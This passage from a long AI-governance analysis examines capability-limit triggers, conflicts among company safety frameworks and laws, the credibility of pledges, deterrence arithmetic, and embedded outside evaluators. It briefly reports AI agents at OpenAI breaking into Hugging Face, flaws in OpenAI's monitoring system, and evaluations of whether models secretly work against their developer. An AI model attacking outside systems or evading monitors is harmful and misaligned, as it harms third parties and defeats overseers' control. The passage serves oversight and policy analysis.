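The best argument for combining a number with a standard is that a precise trigger changes the default. A company would otherwise train its next model while everyone argues about whether the last one was dangerous, but the trigger requires it to stop training while they argue. Rivals know who has to stop and when, and researchers get time to improve the monitors. The standard's vagueness may even accurately reflect how young the science is. Karnofsky makes a related point about company frameworks, which might have taken years to appear if companies had waited to research every part thoroughly.

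However, a limit can be no stronger than the review that decides whether to lift it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a trigger catches 95 percent of dangerous models, but lenient reviewers approve 80 percent of those it catches. The limit then stops 19 percent of dangerous models. A perfect trigger would raise this to only 20 percent, while keeping the old trigger and reducing wrongful approvals to 40 percent would raise it to 57 percent. Developers who spend years negotiating the right unit for perplexity may therefore be improving the trigger when the review matters more.

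OpenAI's pause gives some support to both sides. The company stopped training its most capable models in September, had teams of AI agents attack its defenses, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause led to repairs without any published release condition, but OpenAI decided for itself that the repairs were enough. METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a pilot review, and they said in October that they had not verified OpenAI's fixes for them.

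Whether a numerical trigger combined with a worded condition works depends mostly on who decides if the condition is met and what happens if they cannot agree. If the developer judges its own safeguards, a vague condition lets it resume whenever the pause becomes too expensive, and the trigger does little more than delay development. If an outside panel must approve, and the limit stays in place until it does, a vague condition could halt development indefinitely because no developer would know what evidence to bring. Supporters of a ban might welcome that outcome, but Amodei presumably would not, since he opposes a halt.

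A drafter who cannot yet define the milestone can still name the panel, require it to publish its reasons, and state that the limit holds until the panel approves. Free Press Journal reports that Pachocki also wants developers to agree on norms for red-teaming safety cases before they first use such models, and the panel could require this before it hears a case. Developers would then have a strong commercial reason to help define the milestone, because they could not train past the limit without one.

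## Keeping related commitments consistent

A developer that accepted a limit like this would already have its own frontier safety framework, duties under several laws and a record of public promises. Each of these may be sensible by itself, but one model can fall under all of them, and the company may be unable to obey one without breaking another. Outsiders can look for such conflicts by reading the published texts, without access to the model.

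### A procedure for checking a set of commitments

1. List every trigger and every duty, one per line, with who judges it and when it ends.
2. Take a model and note which triggers it sets off. Ask whether the company could carry out all the resulting duties together. Repeat this for models just above and just below each threshold.
3. Look for levels that have no duty attached.
4. State which text prevails in a conflict, and who decides.
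5. Record each change with its date, its reason, and the past models that the new wording would classify differently.

Most conflicts show up when the drafter compares commitments two at a time. Ten commitments make 45 pairs, which one person can check in a day or two. A few conflicts appear only when three commitments are compared together. Suppose a company must publish its test results within 30 days, must let an outside reviewer check them first, and has a contract that gives the reviewer 45 days. Any two of these terms are compatible, but if the reviewer takes more than 30 days, the company cannot keep all three.

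### One model and four commitments

Suppose a company has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The model has a log-perplexity of 0.74 and a time horizon of 12 hours, and the company has judged it to be below Critical. The company is subject to four hypothetical commitments.

| Commitment | Trigger | Duty | This model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry pact | Log-perplexity below 0.75 | Stop all training of the model until an outside panel approves the company's monitoring | Triggers it |
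| Safety statute | More than 10^26 operations | Within 60 days, send the regulator test results from a copy trained to stop refusing requests | Triggers it |
| Monitoring policy | Level 1: horizon above 8 hours; Level 2: above 16 hours | Level 1: monitor all internal use live; Level 2: none stated | Reaches Level 1 |
| Company framework | Judged Critical | Halt development; below Critical, the company may continue training and release the model | Does not trigger it |

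Comparing them in pairs gives this result:

| Pair | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pact and statute | Conflict | The statute requires further training, which the pact forbids |
| Pact and monitoring policy | Agree | Live monitoring gives the panel something to examine |
| Pact and framework | Unclear | The framework permits training that the pact forbids |
| Statute and monitoring policy | Agree | Testing is internal use, so the company monitors it |
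| Statute and framework | Agree, with a gap | The company may release the model before the regulator sees the results |
| Monitoring policy and framework | Agree, with a gap | Nobody has to monitor customers' use after release |

The pact and the statute conflict because the company has 60 days to do something it is not allowed to do until the panel approves, and the panel may take longer than 60 days. A clause that "the stricter text prevails" would not help, since the pact is stricter about training and the statute is stricter about testing. If the model's log-perplexity had been 0.76, the pact would not have applied and there would have been no conflict. A company that checked only its previous model could easily have missed the conflict.

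If a pact requires a company to stop but the company's own framework allows it to continue, the company can obey both by stopping. If it wants to continue, however, it may cite the framework as permission. One sentence in the framework would prevent this argument: "Nothing in this framework permits what another commitment forbids."

The model's measured horizon is 12 hours, but if the true horizon can be 3.5 times the measured one, it could be as high as 42 hours. The model may therefore already be at Level 2 of the monitoring policy, which has no duty attached.

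To repair the conflict, the parties could add an exception to the pact:

> A developer must stop all training of a model whose log-perplexity is below 0.75 until the panel approves its monitoring, except training that a law requires for safety tests. The developer must do this exempt training on a separate copy, with at most 0.01 percent of the model's original training compute. It must use the copy for nothing else and delete it once the regulator accepts the results.

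For this model, the exception allows 2 × 10^22 operations. If the model has 500 billion parameters, that is enough to train it on about 6.7 billion tokens, which should be ample for removing refusals. Without the cap, a company could continue ordinary training and call it test preparation. The drafter should then repeat the procedure, because an exception can cause new conflicts. Here, a duty to delete the copy immediately could have clashed with a duty to keep evidence for the regulator, so the clause requires the company to keep the copy until the regulator accepts the results.

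### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The same procedure can show how one company's commitments change over time. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, included a pledge not to train more capable models until adequate safeguards were in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to the newsletter Memorandum, Anthropic will now pause only if it is leading the field and the risk of catastrophe is material.

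Anthropic's reason was that if one developer paused alone, the world could become less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would continue and set the pace. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

The duty to pause applies only when both conditions are met, so a company in second place has no duty to pause, however dangerous its model. A leader that pauses for long enough also loses its lead, which ends its duty to pause. Amodei says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, published by WPXI. A company with a three-month lead could therefore resume after about three months, whether or not its safeguards were ready.

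In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that the new policy sets no conditions that Anthropic must meet before releasing a model. He also objects that Anthropic has dropped the measures that kept it able to pause, and worries that it may no longer be prepared to do so. In the LessWrong edition, he says the commitments that still seem to matter most are to publish regular risk reports, maintain a roadmap for safety work, and give Anthropic's leaders, board and independent trust a chance to veto big advances in capability.

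Anthropic has a fair reason not to promise to pause alone indefinitely. That reason does much less to justify giving up preparations for a pause, because an industry-wide slowdown would also require each company to be able to stop. Anthropic is more likely to keep the weaker pledge, though, and rivals can plan better around a modest promise they believe.

Anthropic has sometimes done more than its policy required. Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that when Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode listed decisions that seemed to contradict the company's safety claims, Amodei replied with a list of costly decisions that supported them. One was holding back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. But a rival deciding whether to slow down needs to know what Anthropic will do next time, and a past voluntary delay is weaker evidence of that than a requirement.

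### What Anthropic said in the autumn of 2026

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Ten days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. In a draft prospectus for its share sale, the company told investors that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases was "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development", as Wang and Soni (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*.

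*Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, published by Dagens PS, reports that when Anthropic launched Opus 5.5, it said the essay's call for a slower pace concerned models that can fully automate AI research. The company expected that developers could soon train such models, but did not count its current ones among them. Read that way, the essay is compatible with the release. But the essay's sentence has no such restriction, so readers who took it literally had reason to be surprised by the launch.

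#### The line in the filing

Anthropic filed its public prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. Mowshowitz quotes it as stating that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". He omits the surrounding text, which could affect the line's meaning. Anthropic states on the cover that the information in the prospectus "is not complete and may be changed". The company amended the filing on 2 November, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*, so anyone using the line to criticize or defend Anthropic should quote the final version.

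According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic also disclosed in the October filing that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new base model "for more than a month". The disclosure and the line about timelines can both be accurate if Anthropic decided on the delay itself to protect its model weights, and the call to pace was a proposal for the industry. This fits Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own but wanted everyone to adopt the rest together.

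On 30 November, Amodei listed Anthropic's measures under the heading "Voluntary Actions Taken by Anthropic Towards These Principles". This recast the delay as a step toward pacing the frontier, so the line that Mowshowitz quotes was at least partly out of date after five weeks. Investors and policymakers could reasonably disagree about what Anthropic had promised. A dated note explaining how the essay changed the earlier statement would have fixed this.

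#### The delay and the 14-day wait

The measures of 30 November are easier to compare when separated into triggers and duties. The third row describes Amodei's proposal for a law that would cover every frontier developer.

| Measure | Trigger | Duty | When it ends | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay in pretraining | The next model is due to begin pretraining in November | Wait until January | After at least six weeks, once security and alignment are good enough | Anthropic |
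| 14-day wait | A model that advances the frontier finishes training | Do not use it for research on making later models more capable | After 14 days | Anthropic |
| Proposed law | A developer has a much more capable model | Do not use it to advance the next frontier models | After 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency extends the wait | An agency |

Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continue during the delay, and that Anthropic may use a new model for security and safety work during the 14-day wait once it has found the model safe for internal use. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic could therefore end the 14-day wait without breaking a promise.

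Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Amodei acknowledged 14 days is much shorter than the 60 he wants from a law. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September and its next models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, 48 days later on 9 November. If new frontier models finished training at that interval, a 14-day wait would leave researchers 34 days to use each one for capability research before its successor arrived. With a 60-day wait, they could never use a model for this research until after its successor had finished training. Release dates are only a rough guide to when training ends, but they suggest that Anthropic's experiment will reveal little about the effects of the proposed law.

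A wait that begins when training ends also needs a rule for unfinished models. Otherwise, a company could use a nearly complete version for capability research until the wait begins. The exemption for safety work needs a definition too, since a better method for finding errors in code might serve both safety and capability research.

#### Two more conflicts

Amodei's essay says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. This is a single condition, while a pause under the Responsible Scaling Policy reportedly has two. If Anthropic fell behind a rival and then stopped believing AI could be built safely, it would have to stop under the essay but not under the policy. The policy would presumably take precedence because it is the company's formal commitment, while the essay is on its chief executive's personal website, but readers of the essay could not know that.

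People also disagree about how close the essay's condition is to being met. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. Amodei thinks good choices can make the risks very small. The condition depends on what Anthropic believes, so evidence that convinces Lifland may not affect whether it is met.

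The other conflict is between Amodei's November essay and a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, which the press obtained in October. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In the essay, Amodei wanted an agency to be able to block models that pose an unacceptable risk, and he wanted federal law to leave states free to go further. An Anthropic policy lead had already said the company would revise the language on state law, so its position may have changed between the two texts. If so, a public record of the change would have helped legislators know which version to discuss.

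### When a rival moves first

Companies also make their duties depend on what other companies do. Version 2 of Anthropic's policy, in a clause similar to OpenAI's on rival releases, let the company consider lowering its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to act.

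Such clauses can also delay a pause that everyone wants. In June 2026, Anthropic offered to pause only if its frontier competitors verifiably did the same, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. If every company makes the same offer, each has to wait for the others and none pauses. They could avoid this by making the duty to pause depend on signatures, for example by agreeing that all will pause on 1 March if all have signed by 1 February. They would still need a way to verify the pause after it began.

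#### How marginal risk hides shared harm

Many competitor clauses rely on marginal risk, which is the harm a model adds to what would have happened without it. In a made-up example, suppose that criminals carry out 10 serious attacks a year without AI, and 50 if at least one highly capable model is available without safeguards. Suppose also that two companies release such models.

| Models available without safeguards | Attacks per year |
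|---|---|
| Neither | 10 |
| Only the first company's | 50 |
| Only the second company's | 50 |
| Both | 50 |

Each company can truthfully report that its model adds no attacks, because criminals would otherwise use the other model. Together, the two models cause 40 extra attacks a year. The harm would not fall if only one company restored its safeguards, so a rule based only on marginal risk gives neither company a reason to restore them.

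A limit measured against a moving baseline, as in the earlier example of a novice making a weapon, weakens faster when several companies move the baseline. Suppose that each new model may add at most 2 attacks a year to the number expected with the models already available. If three companies each release two models a year and use the full allowance, the expected number of attacks per year rises by 12 annually. After three years, it is 36 higher, although no release broke the rule. A shared limit of 5 attacks a year above the original level would allow two such releases and block the third.

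A drafter who wants to keep marginal risk as the measure could limit the baseline to what nobody can take back, such as published books and model weights that people have already downloaded. The baseline would exclude a model that runs on a rival's own servers, because the rival could still add safeguards or withdraw it. A clause that lets a company relax its safeguards after a rival's release should also require the company to restore them when the rival restores its own.

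### Company policy and the law

A company that operates internationally also has to compare its policy with several laws. The table lists the main triggers in the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10^25 operations, as a presumption | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 |
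| Size of developer | No minimum | Heaviest duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Main duties above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Main duties | Evaluate the model, reduce risks, secure it, report serious incidents | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents | Publish and follow a safety framework, report safety incidents |
| Time to report an incident | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
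| Start | Duties from August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The invented model, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, would fall under all three laws from January 2027 if its developer earned $2 billion a year. If the developer earned $100 million, the European duties would still apply in full, but the developer would be exempt from the heaviest duties in California and the main ones in New York. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would exceed only the European threshold, even if it were more capable than the first.

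The deadlines differ but don't conflict, since a company that meets the strictest one also meets the others. The company still has to check what counts as an incident in each place. In California, for example, the theft of a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. A company that used this definition everywhere might fail to report a theft that European regulators would want to know about.

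A larger gap is that none of the three laws sets a capability level at which a developer must stop training. Amodei wants an agency to set such levels but gives no values for them. The Indian newspaper Business Standard points out that the laws deal with transparency, testing and accountability but do not limit how quickly models can improve themselves.

Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with the law. According to Calvin's list, this framework is weaker than the Responsible Scaling Policy and has no binding provisions on internal deployment. When a company has a strict voluntary policy and a looser legal one, the state can enforce only the looser one. A legislature could reduce this problem by requiring a company to explain every point on which its legal framework is weaker than its other public commitments.

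Enforcement can discourage ambitious promises, because a company that publishes a strict limit risks a fine that a competitor with a vaguer limit avoids. A legal minimum for what every framework must contain would reduce this disadvantage.

### Correcting a bad threshold

If a company is never allowed to change a commitment, it will sometimes have to keep a bad one. For example, a test may contain mistakes, or a compute threshold may start to cover harmless models. But if a company can change a threshold at any time, it can do so when its next model is about to cross that threshold. SB 53 already requires large developers to publish any material change to their framework, with a justification, within 30 days. This gives outsiders a record, but the change may already have taken effect by the time they read it.

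A drafter can set different rules for loosening and tightening a threshold. In the invented pact, the parties might decide that the floor of 0.75 is too strict and lower it to 0.72. If the pact requires 90 days' notice and doesn't apply the new floor to models that have already fallen below the old one, the model at 0.74 still has to wait for the panel. A tighter floor could take effect immediately, since a delay would give companies time to finish the models that the parties were worried about.

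Over time this would make limits stricter, because the parties could tighten them overnight after every scare but would need months to loosen them. Companies might eventually leave a voluntary pact. To prevent this, an emergency tightening could expire after six months unless the panel confirmed it. Some changes, such as replacing a test with a better one, loosen a limit for one model and tighten it for another. Before retiring the old test, the company should run both tests on its recent models and publish any difference in the verdicts.

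Companies' commitments can be compatible even if their thresholds differ. If every company used the same flawed test, they would all miss a danger that a different test might reveal. But companies do need to agree on what happens when their tests give different results, for instance that any company whose test reveals a danger must tell the others within a week.

Under the notice rule, Anthropic could still have dropped its pause pledge in 2026. It would have had to announce the change three months ahead and keep the old pledge for any model that had already reached a level the pledge covered.

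## Giving outsiders reason to believe the commitment

A company that gives three months' notice before changing a pledge tells its rivals when the pledge will end, but they still need some reason to believe it is keeping the pledge until then. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem for decades, mostly in job applicants, criminals and hostile governments, and much of their work also applies to AI developers.

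### When a promise is believable

Cheap talk is a statement that takes no effort or expense to make and that nobody can check. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analyzed it in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), using a model in which someone who knows a fact sends a message to someone who has to act on it. As the two sides' interests diverge, the messages that the listener can believe become vaguer, until the listener should ignore them altogether. "Our new model is below the limit" is cheap talk if nobody can check it, because a company that had crossed the limit would say the same.

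Cheap talk can still help parties who want the same thing. If two companies would each prefer to stop as long as the other does too, an announcement may be enough for them to stop on the same day. Announcements are much less useful if each company would rather continue while the other stops, because each then gains by falsely announcing a pause.

Costly signals can be more informative. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence showed that a degree can tell employers something about applicants even if the course teaches nothing useful, as long as able people find it easier to complete. The signal works because it costs some people more than others. Suppose being believed is worth 4 units to a company (the figures are invented). Publishing detailed safety data costs an honest company 2 units, but costs a company with something to hide 6, because it has to fake the data or face the consequences.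 Only the honest company will publish. If publishing cost both companies 2, both would do it, and outsiders could not tell which was honest.

A company can also make it harder for itself to break its commitment. Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain by giving up options. James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) compares two ways a government can show that it means what it says. It can sink costs, for example by mobilizing troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. Or it can tie its hands by making a public threat, so that it suffers politically at home only if it backs down.

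An AI company can make its commitment more believable by sinking costs, such as by pausing training for two weeks, or by tying its hands, such as by signing a contract that lets an outside evaluator publish what she finds. For a capability limit, tying hands is usually more convincing, because the money a company lost last year does not reduce what it could gain by cheating next year.

### How earlier promises fared

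In July 2023 OpenAI and other leading developers made voluntary commitments to the White House, including internal and external red-teaming before major public releases of models more powerful than any then available. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces the commitments. More companies signed them later.

Jennifer Wang and colleagues built a detailed scoring scheme from the eight commitments and applied it to 16 companies' public disclosures in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was just over 50 percent. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

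A company that protected its weights well but published nothing about it would also have scored zero, so those zeros don't show that 11 companies left their weights unprotected. But like the researchers, anyone relying on the promise could not tell which companies had protected their weights.

Governments had similar trouble. Several developers pledged in 2023 to let Britain's AI Safety Institute test their models. By June 2024, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had done so, according to *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024). OpenAI had shared models after launch, but it was unclear whether the institute had seen any of them beforehand.

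A number in a promise does not necessarily give outsiders more reason to believe it. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to research on aligning superintelligence. Jan Leike, who had helped lead that research, later claimed that the company had not kept the commitment. Altman then reaffirmed a pledge of at least 20 percent of computing resources for safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. Outsiders could not settle the disagreement, because "safety" could cover far more than Leike's research and only OpenAI could measure how its computing power was used.

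### What OpenAI gave up in 2026

OpenAI's pauses required sacrifices that a promise alone would not. In August 2026, it stopped deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and also held back its largest planned run. OpenAI does not quantify how much the wider pause that followed in September set it back against competitors.

By Spence's reasoning, a pause is informative if a company that cared less about safety would not have paused. OpenAI paused after its agents had broken into Hugging Face and while more incidents were coming to light. California's attorney general opened a formal investigation in September. A company worried only about lawsuits and its reputation might well have paused too. The pauses are decent evidence that OpenAI will stop for a week or two when its own systems get out of control. They are weaker evidence that it would stop because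 an internal measurement had passed an agreed threshold, when nothing was visibly wrong and customers were waiting.

OpenAI also gave something up by publishing the perplexity figures, and in this case no incident forced it to. Hindustan Times points out that AI companies usually guard such data as trade secrets, and Pachocki acknowledges that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Mowshowitz, citing the METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, also thinks the disclosure puts OpenAI at a real disadvantage.

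OpenAI may have given up little by publishing, though. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, think that most leading companies already understand the industry's general technical metrics. A company's own results are more sensitive, but a company with good results may like to show them. The publication probably matters most because OpenAI has now put a series of values on record, so people could notice if later values jumped suspiciously or OpenAI suddenly stopped publishing them. Anthropic published its own curve 12 days later, which at least suggests that one company's disclosure can prompt another's.

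### When a breach does not pay

Gary Becker gave the economic account of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Applied to a capability limit, it says that a company which only weighs gains against losses will keep to the limit if

> p × L > G

G is what the company gains from a breach, L is what it loses if caught, and p is the chance that others both detect the breach and accept that it is one. If G is 1 and L is 4 (invented values), p must be above 0.25. Since p has two parts, a drafter can fail on either of them:

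> p = chance of detection × chance that others accept it as a breach

| Limit | Chance of detection | Chance of acceptance | p | p × L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear limit that outsiders can measure | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Vague standard | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Precise number that only the developer measures | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Under the vague standard, outsiders find half of all breaches, but in 60 percent of those cases the company successfully argues that its model's help was not "significant". Nobody would dispute a breach of the precise number, but outsiders would rarely find out about one. In this example, replacing words with a private measurement makes cheating more attractive.

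A company that keeps to the limit may also face a false accusation, which weakens deterrence because obeying no longer guarantees safety. If q is the chance of such an accusation, the condition becomes

> (p − q) × L > G

Under the earlier ceiling of 40 hours, with the same measurement error, a forbidden 50-hour model fails the test 64 percent of the time (p) and a permitted 30-hour model fails 33 percent of the time (q). If outsiders run the test and treat every failure as a breach, p − q is only 0.31, barely above 0.25, although p alone is well above it.

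#### Making the loss larger

If a breach has a 10% chance of being detected, the loss from being caught has to be more than ten times the gain from the breach to deter it. California fines a company at most $1 million for breaking its own framework, which is far too little. Even if detection were certain, that fine would not deter a breach worth $2 million.

The state's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, could cost much more. Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to make the company give up any profits from practices he considers risky, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Yet giving up the profit is not enough to deter a breach. If the loss equals the gain, p would have to be greater than 1, which is impossible. A company that might get away with a breach must stand to lose several times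 what it would gain.

The legal theory in California's suit against OpenAI may matter more than the money. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta calls the company's safety promises deceptive and relies on a law against "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices. If he wins on that point, a company that publishes a safety promise in California will be bound by it, even if it didn't intend to be. No court has tested the allegations, and OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major developer has identified.

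Deterrence has no effect on a company that breaks a limit without knowing it. OpenAI underestimated the model that attacked Hugging Face, and a larger penalty would not have corrected the estimate, although it might have persuaded the company to test more carefully. Outsiders who can find breaches are useful whether or not the company knows about them, so most proposals try to raise the chance of detection.

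### Published measurements and a common test

Published measurements let outsiders follow a trend and look for contradictions, but outsiders still cannot see how the company made the measurement or which models it left out. Fist and colleagues note that companies have no duty to disclose most of the key information about how far AI is automating AI research, so they disclose it in a limited way or not at all. Publication alone therefore does little for detection, but it does raise L, because a company that publishes a false figure is in more trouble than one that says nothing, and every employee who has seen the true figure can recognize the lie.

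A shared held-out test would remove the developer's control over the measurement. An intermediary would keep a secret collection of text, run each company's base model on it, and report the result in bits per byte. Outsiders would see comparable numbers from an organization that doesn't sell models. The intermediary would need fresh text for each round, in case the old text had leaked into a company's training data.

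A dishonest company could still submit last year's model. To prevent this, a rule could require it to publish a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, for each version of its model during training. An inspector could later confirm that the model in use came from the version that the intermediary tested. This would not reveal models that the company never declared, or anything a declared model learned after pretraining.

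### Embedded evaluators

An evaluator who works inside the company can look for undeclared models. On 12 September 2026, Amodei pledged to give such evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic has gone furthest with METR. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It has given up the right to block METR's assessments, and can ask METR to remove only narrow categories of material, such as customer data or details of model architecture. METR may say publicly what kind of material it had to remove and whether it agreed. These terms constrain Anthropic, at least while the arrangement lasts.

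OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on 16 November. The table compares their work with METR's at Anthropic and draws mainly on UA.News and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Narrow categories of information that it must leave out |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with limits on which staff they can consult |
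| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Only that run in the first phase |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Mowshowitz welcomes the program but does not think it meets Altman's pledge. He points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is the most serious gap for someone deciding whether to trust a capability limit. The projects may find dangerous behavior that OpenAI missed and still not show a rival whether the company kept a promise.

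Limited access to employees and their messages is another weakness. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

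#### Who decides what the public reads

Evaluators often know more than they can publish. METR's (2025) review of OpenAI's testing of its gpt-oss models originally compared a published paper with an earlier draft to show how OpenAI had responded to a request for clearer criteria on its thresholds. OpenAI considered the draft confidential and asked METR to remove the comparison. METR says its conclusions stayed the same, but readers lost some of the evidence for judging OpenAI's response.

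In the pilot that METR and Redwood Research ran at OpenAI in July and August 2026, the company received a 61-page report and the public a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Apollo has since obtained better terms. It can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo still cannot publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, which gives OpenAI some reason not to refuse too often.

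#### Too few evaluators, and some with other business

A handful of people can examine only part of a large company. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", in comments collected by Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He sells security services, but the investigation after the Hugging Face attack supports him. The outside investigators had six days on site in total and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, complained that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

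Scope affects p directly. If evaluators see 30 percent of a company's training runs and would notice 80 percent of the breaches in those runs, the chance of detection is 0.24, which fails the test in the earlier example. If they see 60 percent of the runs, it rises to 0.48. (Both calculations assume that the company does not know which runs they will look at. If it does, it can put the forbidden work elsewhere.)

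Evaluators may also have reasons to be lenient with the companies they assess. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays for the work, though the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Goodfire reportedly turned down an acquisition by OpenAI worth more than $5 billion, which is evidence of its independence, but much of its project resembles contract work for OpenAI.

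### Employees who speak up

Employees already know what outsiders are trying to find out. Suppose that 50 people at a company know about a breach and each has a 2 percent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports is

> 1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64 percent

If fear of dismissal halves each person's willingness to speak up, the chance that someone does falls to 39 percent. If willingness stays at 2 percent but the company lets only ten people know, the chance falls to 18 percent. Legal protection therefore works partly by making secrecy harder. A company that cannot frighten its staff has to hide the information from them, which is difficult because training a frontier model takes many people.

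California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing serious risks when they report dangers or violations. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had removed contract clauses that required staff to stay silent and that let it revoke stock options already granted. But in October 2026 it fired three employees for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, who led the 2025 paper on monitorability, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

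Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and the effect on other employees is the same either way. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to third parties. If that is accurate, embedded evaluators will also learn less, because they depend on staff to tell them where to look.

An employee's report still has to persuade people. A company can easily dispute an engineer's claim that a model "seemed too capable", but an engineer who says that it measured 0.74 against a floor of 0.75 can point to a file. A precise limit therefore makes whistleblowers more effective even if outsiders cannot run the measurement, and this is the best answer to the low p in the last row of the deterrence table.

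### Audits and the White House Accord

An auditor checks what a company did against a written requirement, usually at set intervals. The six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September all accepted some form of auditing. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document that sets out four layers: internal controls on models, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent board committee.

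The Accord is voluntary. According to Mint, President Trump called it "morally binding" rather than legally enforceable. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reports that the federal task force he set up afterwards has no stated role in enforcing it. The signatories did acknowledge that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

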